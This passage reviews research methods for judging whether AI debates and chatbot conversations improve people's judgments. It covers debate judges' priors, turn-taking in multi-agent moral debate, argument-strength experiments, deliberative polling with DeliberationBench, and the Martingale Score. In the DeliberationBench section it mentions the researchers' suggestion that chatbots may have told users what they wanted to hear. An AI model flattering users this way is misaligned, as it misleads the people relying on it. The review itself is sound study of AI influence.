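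A debater can win without shifting the verdict, because the judge may already favor its side. This matters little when comparing two debaters, since both argued each side and the judge's preference helps them equally. It matters much more for the finding in the paper's title, that models are more persuasive when they defend their own beliefs. Suppose the judge shares a debater's view on 80% of the questions and no argument ever changes its verdict. The debater will win 80% of the time when defending its own view and 20% of the time when defending the opposite one. A researcher who counted wins would wrongly conclude that belief has a large effect on persuasion.

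The judge may well have shared many of the debaters' views. All the models learn from large amounts of human writing, and some questions have an answer that few would dispute, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe. The verdicts also depended little on who was arguing. In repeated trials of the same question, the judge chose the same side 78% of the time on average in consultancies and about 85% in debates. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. One side may instead have had better arguments available every time. An unaided verdict on each question would help separate these explanations.

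The missing prior matters more because the side that won less often had the higher-rated arguments. Carro and colleagues asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare arguments that the same debater had made for and against its own view. It tended to prefer the arguments against the debater's view, and rated them as clearer and more relevant. They suggest that defending a view one doesn't hold takes more effort and may produce more elaborate arguments. If the judge already agreed with the debaters' views, this would also explain why the higher-rated arguments won less often, although GPT-5-chat may have had biases of its own.

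### How turn-taking changes verdict revision

Speaking order also affected verdicts. When the debaters in that study spoke in turn, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in all but one pairing. The second speaker could answer the first within each round and always had the last word.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, studied turn-taking in debates with no separate judge. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed 1,000 everyday conflicts from a Reddit community where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked the conflicts on which Reddit users disagreed most. Each model chose one of five verdicts, including that the writer, everyone or nobody was at fault.

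In the simultaneous format, two models first gave verdicts independently. If they disagreed, each read the other's verdict and explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds. The first-round verdicts therefore serve as unaided priors.

| Pair | Disagreed at first | First model changed its verdict | Second model changed its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude | 33.9% | 3.1% | 28.2% |
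| GPT and Gemini | 46.4% | 0.6% | 41.2% |
| Claude and Gemini | 47.0% | 34.1% | 33.3% |

These percentages are shares of all 1,000 conflicts, including those where the models agreed at once. When Gemini and GPT initially disagreed, Gemini changed its verdict in about 89% of the debates and GPT changed its verdict in about 1%.

GPT seems almost impossible to sway in this format, but not when the models take turns. When GPT could see Claude's verdict before answering, they agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time, up from 66% when they answered independently. When GPT went first, they agreed only 40% of the time. Seeing GPT's answer did not make Claude more likely to agree, and may have made it less likely.

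Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate each language model's tendency to repeat its own verdict from its tendency to follow others in the same round. Having given a verdict in the previous round multiplied GPT's odds of giving it again by 8.3, Claude's by 4.4 and Gemini's by 2.8. Each time another model had already given a verdict in the current round, the odds of choosing that verdict rose by a factor of 9.2 for GPT and 5.2 for Gemini, but did not change for Claude (a factor of 1.0). GPT thus had the strongest tendency both to repeat its own verdict and to follow others.

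When models take turns, one that answers second has already seen an argument before it gives its first verdict, so counting its later changes misses any effect the argument had on that first verdict. Researchers could measure this effect by comparing the model's first verdict with the one it gives independently on the same conflict.

More revision did not reliably bring agreement either. When the researchers told the three models to value consensus as much as correctness, all three changed their verdicts more often but did not reach consensus more often. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-source model, had the highest revision rate (45%) but reached agreement least often. Some of these changes may be random, since the researchers ran each debate only once.

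In debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, the overlap in the values that models cited in their explanations rose by 30% to 60%. Claude and Gemini often took up GPT's emphasis on personal autonomy and boundaries. Sachdeva and van Nuenen treat this borrowing as a rough sign of which values were convincing. However, a model may adopt a verdict for some other reason and then copy the explanation that came with it.

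### Whether reasons change moral decisions

People's judgments can shift without their responding to a reason. In the third week of *How stable are moral judgments*, people who had changed a rating between the first two weeks were more likely than others to change it again. Only about 17% of the earlier changes came from people who said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their minds. To test whether reasons matter, researchers therefore have to vary the reasons they give participants.

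Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, had people choose between two options in a moral dilemma. They then had people read reasons for the option they had chosen, the other option, or both, and choose again. The group that read only reasons for their own choice is a useful control because its members also answered twice and spent time considering reasons about the same dilemma.

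Opposing reasons changed more decisions than supporting ones did, but the difference was consistently small. Most people kept their first decision whichever reasons they read, and that decision predicted the final one much better than the reasons did. People also rated the reasons for their own choice more favorably. Stanley and colleagues say biased evaluation partly explains why people resisted changing their decisions. This may be right, but people might also have chosen an option because they already found the reasons for it stronger. A low flip rate could therefore mean that people were stubborn or that the reasons told them nothing new.

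Another experiment, reported in *Justification optional*, found that 1,269 people accepted moral advice from ChatGPT no more readily with an ethical justification than without one. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral adviser. If they had tested only the advice with reasons, they might have credited the reasons with a shift that the advice alone would have produced.

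### What varying argument strength adds

Researchers can also test whether stronger reasons move people more than weaker ones. They randomly assign people to read either a strong or a weak argument for the same conclusion, then compare the ratings. The unaided prior drops out of this comparison:

(rating after strong − prior) − (rating after weak − prior) = rating after strong − rating after weak

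Regression to the mean, the effects of answering twice, and the effect of merely reading an argument cancel for the same reason, as long as they are equal in both groups. The remaining difference measures how much people respond to the strength of an argument, which a shift alone does not measure. The table shows two invented groups of judges.

| Judges | Shift after a strong argument | Shift after a weak argument | Average shift | Response to strength |
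|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1.5 points | 1.3 points | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Group B | 1.2 points | 0.2 points | 0.7 points | 1.0 points |

Group A moves twice as far on average, but hardly distinguishes between the arguments. A researcher who tested only strong arguments would find that A moves further, but not that a weak argument would have moved it almost as much. The prior still helps show whether the weak argument persuaded people a little, had no effect or pushed them the other way.

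Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, gave participants a scenario about consensual incest between adult siblings, which people tend to condemn emotionally and to keep condemning when they hear arguments. Participants read a strong or a weak argument defending the siblings, with or without extra time to think. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among people with the extra time. This suggested that people can respond to the quality of a moral argument, but need to reflect on it first. If so, researchers who measure a shift immediately after an argument could miss a difference that would emerge a few minutes later.

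The method needs a standard of argument strength that is independent of how convincing readers find the argument. If researchers call an argument strong because earlier readers found it convincing, a larger shift shows only that new readers agree with the earlier ones. Even with a good standard, people can respond to a strong argument and reach the wrong verdict, because a false conclusion can have a strong argument in its favor. Both of Paxton and colleagues' arguments defended the siblings, so people who responded to the strong one became more accepting of the siblings' behavior. This improved their verdicts only if the behavior is acceptable.

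The original finding has also not held up well. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), which shares its main title with the original, reports two larger replications with Czech students, who had either no extra time or two minutes to think. In the first replication, with 347 students, neither argument strength nor time affected the ratings. In the second, with 717, the strong argument had a very small advantage, regardless of thinking time. The replication researchers conclude that the original pattern either does not exist or depends on the setting or the people involved. Their results don't show that people ignore argument quality in general, since both replications used the same scenario, which the original researchers chose because people's judgments about it are hard to change.

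## Without an answer key, what could show that a shift was an improvement?

Comparing how people respond to strong and weak arguments shows whether they are sensitive to the quality of reasons, but people who are can still reach the wrong verdict. To show that a shift was an improvement, a researcher needs a standard independent of the shift. An answer key provides one for factual questions. For questions of policy and value, researchers have compared shifts with those produced by a trusted process of public discussion. They have also checked whether judges revise their beliefs according to the rules of probability.

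### Deliberative polling

In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public answers questions about policy proposals, discusses the proposals under favorable conditions, and answers the same questions again. The political scientist James Fishkin created the method in 1988. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, there have been more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

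*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a poll called America in One Room. Over a long weekend in Dallas in 2019, 523 registered voters considered 47 proposals on issues such as immigration and taxes. They received briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, discussed the proposals in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned experts with competing views. They rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor) before receiving the materials and again at the end. A control group of 844 people gave both sets of ratings without the materials or the discussions.

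The result is a verdict shift in which each participant's earlier rating serves as the unaided prior. For example, Republicans' average support for resettling fewer refugees fell from 7.05 to 4.72, and Democrats' fell from 3.30 to 2.39. The control group's views changed very little. Most researchers who study policy persuasion would call such a result influence. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab goes further and says the changes "represent the conclusions the public would reach" with more opportunity to become informed and engaged.

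The case for this interpretation depends on the process. An advisory committee with differing views checks the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. Participants answer confidential questionnaires and don't have to reach a group decision, which should reduce the pressure to agree with others. Fishkin and colleagues also report that participants' knowledge increased.

### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

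*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as a standard for AI influence. Its 65 proposals come from four polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023. Some concern taxes, energy or voting, while others come from a forum run with Meta about how AI chatbots should behave.

The researchers asked 4,088 Americans to rate the proposals on one topic before and after a conversation with one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. About three-quarters discussed the topic with the model, and the rest, a control group, chatted about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone, and the discussions lasted ten minutes on average.

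For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average signed shift after the conversations with the shift in the original poll. The two were positively associated for the proposals on American policy (p = 0.02) and on chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no significant association on either set (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). The researchers conclude that discussing the topic, rather than merely talking to a chatbot, produced the association.

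The control result is weaker evidence than it may seem because the control group had only about 85 people per topic, compared with 255 in the discussion group, so random variation could more easily have hidden an association. The researchers also report separate tests for the two groups, a practice Bland and Altman warn against.

Even so, the comparison adds information beyond the size of a shift. Two chatbots that shift opinion equally far in opposite directions can't both match the direction of the shift in a deliberative poll. If the poll's shift was an improvement, a match is some evidence that the chatbot's was too.

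### A difference in the spread of opinion

After the conversations, the standard deviation of people's ratings, a measure of their spread, rose by 0.11 points on American policy and 0.10 on chatbots, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told users what they wanted to hear, though they did not test this.

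These figures may overstate the contrast in spread. The increase after the conversations did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07). Spread can also fall when people merely answer the same survey twice. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) found this in two forums run with Meta, including the one that DeliberationBench uses. In that forum's control group, which only completed the two surveys, the variance of opinion (the square of the standard deviation) fell by 5.8% on the median question. If the standard deviation was about 3 points, it would have fallen by about 0.09 points, two-thirds of the 0.13 that DeliberationBench attributes to the polls.

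Deliberation doesn't always bring people's opinions closer together either. In the earlier of the two forums, variance rose on 28 of 71 questions among people who deliberated, but on only two in the control group. A rise in variance therefore doesn't by itself show that people deliberated badly.

### Why trust the poll's shift?

DeliberationBench uses one shift to evaluate another, since a deliberative poll's result is also a shift from an unaided prior. Hewitt and colleagues reply that people can endorse the process without agreeing on which way opinion should move. For example, supporters and opponents of a wealth tax might both accept that a balanced discussion is a fair way to change someone's mind.

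This reply assumes that the opinion changes in deliberative polls come mainly from good influences, such as new information, reflection and discussion. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt state this assumption openly. They also have to assume that a different random sample would have shifted in roughly the same way.

The evidence on what causes the shifts is mixed. Fishkin and colleagues report that when researchers tested the parts of a deliberative poll separately, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. This suggests that discussion causes most of the change, but people in a discussion can change their opinions because they hear good reasons or because they want to fit in.

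Goyal and colleagues looked for signs of each in a 2021 poll of 617 people in 116 small groups. An AI model rated 6,232 statements from the discussions for support (from 0 to 2), justification and novelty. Each additional point of average support within a group was associated with a 1.60-point larger shift toward the proposal on the 0–10 scale. This increase was about 2.07 points when statements were one point better justified than average on a five-point scale, and about 1.13 points when they were one point worse. Novelty made no detectable difference.

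The role of justification is consistent with people responding to reasons. However, a statement scored well if it included examples or anecdotes, which could be misleading. The organizers also assigned people to groups at random, so some people may have moved further toward a proposal because their group was more supportive of it. The poll had no control group, and people may have changed their minds while reading the briefing materials and then voiced their new opinions in the discussion.

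Goyal and colleagues also examined whether the order of people from most to least supportive changed. If everyone moves the same proportion of the way toward the group's average, that order stays the same. If individuals reconsider for their own reasons, it should change more. In the 2023 forum, the typical chance that two people kept the same order on a question was about 69% in the control group and 66% among those who deliberated. The difference was small but appeared on 41 of 44 questions.

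The researchers think this reordering may indicate that people engaged with the arguments. It could also happen if deliberation made people's answers more random, or if each small group pulled its members toward a different average.

### Choices in the poll and reasons in the chat

Deliberative polls also depend on the organizers' choices. Participants consider a fixed set of proposals, and someone has to write the questions and select the arguments. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) adds that the results describe the opinions of a hypothetical, better-informed public, not the actual one.

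Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can select briefing materials from a completely neutral standpoint. They also note that the method comes from Western liberal traditions, that all their data are American, and that polls go out of date. They left out immigration, the subject of some of the largest shifts in America in One Room, because the relevant facts had changed since the poll.

A more serious possibility is that polls and chatbots share a bias. The people who write briefing materials may favor the same policies as the people who wrote the texts that language models learn from. Chatbots could then shift opinion in the same direction as the polls because both present the same side more persuasively. A correlation between the two sets of shifts doesn't show whether the cause is a shared bias or shared good reasons.

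A correlation between two sets of shifts doesn't even guarantee that their directions match. Suppose a poll shifts support for four proposals by +1, +0.5, 0 and −0.5 points, while a chatbot shifts it by +2, +1.5, +1 and +0.5. The correlation is perfect, because the chatbot's shift is always one point higher than the poll's. But the chatbot moved people twice as far on the first proposal and in the opposite direction on the last.

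Kroner Dale and colleagues accept that even when the directions match, a model could have moved people with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. They recommend combining the benchmark with tests of whether a model increases belief in true information and represents different viewpoints fairly.

A chatbot might also improve on the poll. If the briefing materials contained an error and a chatbot corrected it, opinion could move in the opposite direction for a good reason. Hewitt and colleagues consider this a significant concern and recommend investigating large differences one at a time. They would worry about a zero or negative correlation, but they don't treat a correlation of 1 as the ideal or want developers to train models to match the polls. Used this way, the benchmark can help identify influence that needs a closer look, but a good result doesn't show that a model improved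 anyone's judgment.

### The Martingale Score

Researchers can also test how judges update without deciding which direction is right. A judge who follows Bayes' rule should expect future changes in belief to average zero, the same property that makes expected squared movement equal the expected fall in uncertainty. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use it to test language models. They fit a line to beliefs about many questions:

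change in belief = a + M × prior belief + error

The slope, M, is the Martingale Score. It equals the covariance between the prior and the change in belief, divided by the variance of the priors. If the expected change is zero at every prior, that covariance is zero, and so is the slope. A nonzero slope means that the prior predicts how the belief will change. With a score of 0.1, claims that start at 80% and 30% end up 5 points further apart on average. He et al. call a positive slope "belief entrenchment."

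They tested six models on three kinds of question. The forecasting questions came from Metaculus and Polymarket, two sites where people predict future events. The value-laden questions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. The third kind asked whether a conference should accept a research paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They were told to think critically, told to argue only for their existing belief, or given no special instructions. GPT-4o read the text and assigned a probability after each step.

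The table summarizes the 18 combinations of model and instructions for forecasting and value-laden questions. The averages are simple means of the published scores.

| Questions and method | Average score | Positive scores | Significantly positive scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, step by step | 0.04 | 18 of 18 | 15 |
| Forecasting, debate | −0.01 | 6 of 18 | 0 |
| Value-laden, step by step | 0.10 | 18 of 18 | 18 |
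| Value-laden, debate | 0.07 | 17 of 18 | 4 |

Step-by-step reasoning was more predictable on value-laden questions than on forecasts for every model and type of instruction. Debate scored lower than step-by-step reasoning on both kinds of question, but had a higher average score on decisions about research papers (0.14 against 0.06). In a combined analysis of all three kinds of question, He and colleagues found that debate reduced entrenchment.

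These scores measure change per step, so a small slope can add up. If the same slope applied over five steps, a score of 0.10 would widen the gap between two beliefs by about 60%. Any comparison between debate and step-by-step reasoning therefore also depends on how much text counts as a step.

The main reason to think the Martingale Score could stand in for an answer key is its link to accuracy. In forecasting, combinations with Martingale Scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. For step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero went with a Brier score slightly below 0.25, which a judge would get by always answering 50%, while a Martingale Score of 0.04 went with a Brier score above 0.25.

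### What the slope can miss

A judge can score zero without updating well, for example by ignoring every argument. A judge who tosses a coin to decide whether to move each belief up or down by 10 points also scores zero on average, although this random movement worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01. A judge who raises every belief by 10 points is perfectly predictable but still scores zero, because the change is the same at every prior.

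Regression to the mean pushes the slope in the negative direction. If the errors in the measured priors are unrelated to anything else, they add the following to the slope:

− variance of the errors ÷ variance of the measured priors

If the standard deviation is 25 percentage points for the measured priors and 5 for the errors, the slope falls by 0.04. That drop would cancel out the average score for step-by-step forecasting.

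The problem is much worse with human survey answers. Nobody deliberated in the control groups that Goyal and colleagues studied, yet the typical correlation between a person's first rating and the change in it was −0.58 in one forum and −0.53 in the other, which implies slopes of roughly −0.6 and −0.5. The correlations were only slightly stronger among people who did deliberate. To use the score on people, researchers would therefore have to compare the slope with a control group's.

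For language models, measurement error biases the scores downward, which makes the positive scores stronger evidence of entrenchment. The near-zero scores for debates about forecasts are harder to interpret, because the error could have hidden some entrenchment. But GPT-4o assigned the probabilities for a whole series of steps at once, so some of its errors may have been the same before and after and canceled out.

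A positive Martingale Score can also come from good updating. Suppose a judge gives half of a set of claims a 30% chance of being true and the other half a 70% chance, but only 10% of the first half and 90% of the second are true. After the judge sees conclusive evidence on every claim, the average belief falls from 30% to 10% in the first half and rises from 70% to 90% in the second. The Martingale Score is +1, while the Brier score improves from 0.13 to a perfect 0. The changes were predictable because the priors were too cautious, not because the judge clung to them. Models that answer tentatively at first and then work through the problem could show the same pattern.

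The score may also describe GPT-4o's beliefs rather than the reasoning model's. He and colleagues asked GPT-4o, as an independent observer, for its own assessment after each step. GPT-4o was therefore judging another model's arguments, and a positive score may partly reflect how it responds to one-sided reasoning. Ratings from two people and three other models correlated with GPT-4o's at between 0.72 and 0.88. This agreement shows that the ratings did not depend much on who gave them, but it does not show that the reasoning model held those beliefs.

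*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) avoids this problem by testing the same property on multiple-choice questions, where researchers can read the probability a model gives each answer. It treats coherence as separate from accuracy and calibration. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) uses another measure, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, and reports that larger and more capable models update more coherently. But coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, because someone can start with a badly mistaken belief and revise it exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

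The link between the Martingale Score and accuracy is also least certain where a substitute for an answer key would be most useful. He et al. did not establish the link for decisions about research papers, which they say is possibly because acceptance decisions are noisy, and they could not test it on value-laden questions. The higher scores on those questions may mean that the models reasoned worse about values or that the first ratings were more cautious, and evidence from forecasting can't settle which explanation is right.

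### What "better" can mean for a question of value

Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers, but researchers do not have to settle that to ask whether people became better informed, whether their views became more coherent, and whether they would endorse the change on later reflection.

Being better informed is the easiest of these to measure, because many factual questions relevant to a value question have an answer key. In a study of a wealth tax, researchers could ask how many households would pay it and how much similar taxes have raised elsewhere. They could report beneficial and harmful flips on these questions next to the shift in support for the tax. This would reveal cases where a chatbot became more persuasive by making less accurate claims, as happened in some policy experiments.

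People can still learn facts and change their minds for unrelated reasons. Someone might learn what the tax would raise but support it because the chatbot was friendly. To test this, researchers could give another randomly chosen group the same facts in a neutral briefing. If both groups ended up with similar average ratings, the facts could account for most of the shift. If the chatbot moved people much further, something else about the conversation probably mattered. In either case, the facts alone wouldn't settle whether the tax is a good idea.

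Measuring coherence requires questions whose answers constrain one another, and DeliberationBench includes some. One proposal would have chatbots use a person's past conversations even without informing the person, and another would have them do so if the person is informed. Anyone who supports the first but opposes the second needs an unusual reason. Researchers could count such combinations before and after a conversation and compare the change with a control group's. Careless answers also produce these combinations, so finding fewer of them might only mean that people paid more attention the second time.

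Others have proposed broader measures of this kind. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) calls for benchmarks covering coherent preferences, perspective-taking, and consensus formation. *Can LLMs deliberate?* introduces DelibSim, which evaluates groups of AI models on the quality of their discussion and reasoning about contested questions of value. Consensus is a questionable sign of improvement, since requiring it made panels of Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. A coherent view can also be a bad one. A person with conflicting opinions can restore consistency by giving up either of them, and a skilled advocate might persuade them to give up the better one.

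Asking people whether they endorse a change on later reflection lets them evaluate it by their own values. The simplest evidence is whether the change lasts, and changes in deliberative polls do not last well. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed participants in America in One Room again ten months later. They calculated a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative) by averaging ratings of the proposals that had most divided the parties.

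| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| All five issues | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Most of the shift had disappeared, and the rest appeared to vanish in comparison with the control group. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll is meant to find out what people think while the issues are fresh in their minds and they have engaged with competing arguments. The researchers expect views to revert later, as memories fade and people return to their usual news sources and friends. They also found lasting differences in how participants voted, which they attribute to greater political engagement.

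This is a reasonable defense, because a view can fade without anyone rejecting it. But it also means that participants' later opinions don't confirm that the shift was an improvement. Someone who has forgotten the arguments can't judge the change well, whether it came from a deliberative poll or a chatbot.

A better test would help people reflect before asking whether they endorse the shift. Months after a conversation, researchers could give participants the main arguments on both sides, explain how the chatbot had tried to influence them, and show them their two earlier ratings without revealing which came first. The researchers could then ask which rating better fits each participant's considered view. A control group that hadn't talked with the chatbot could choose between their own two ratings, which would differ only through chance and outside events. If the chatbot group chose their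 later rating more often than the control group did, that would be evidence that they endorsed the change.

This test would be especially useful for covert persuasion, because people might reject a change once they learned how it happened. But the result would still depend on which arguments were selected, as it does in a deliberative poll. People could also endorse a view because the persuasion had changed the standards by which they judged it.
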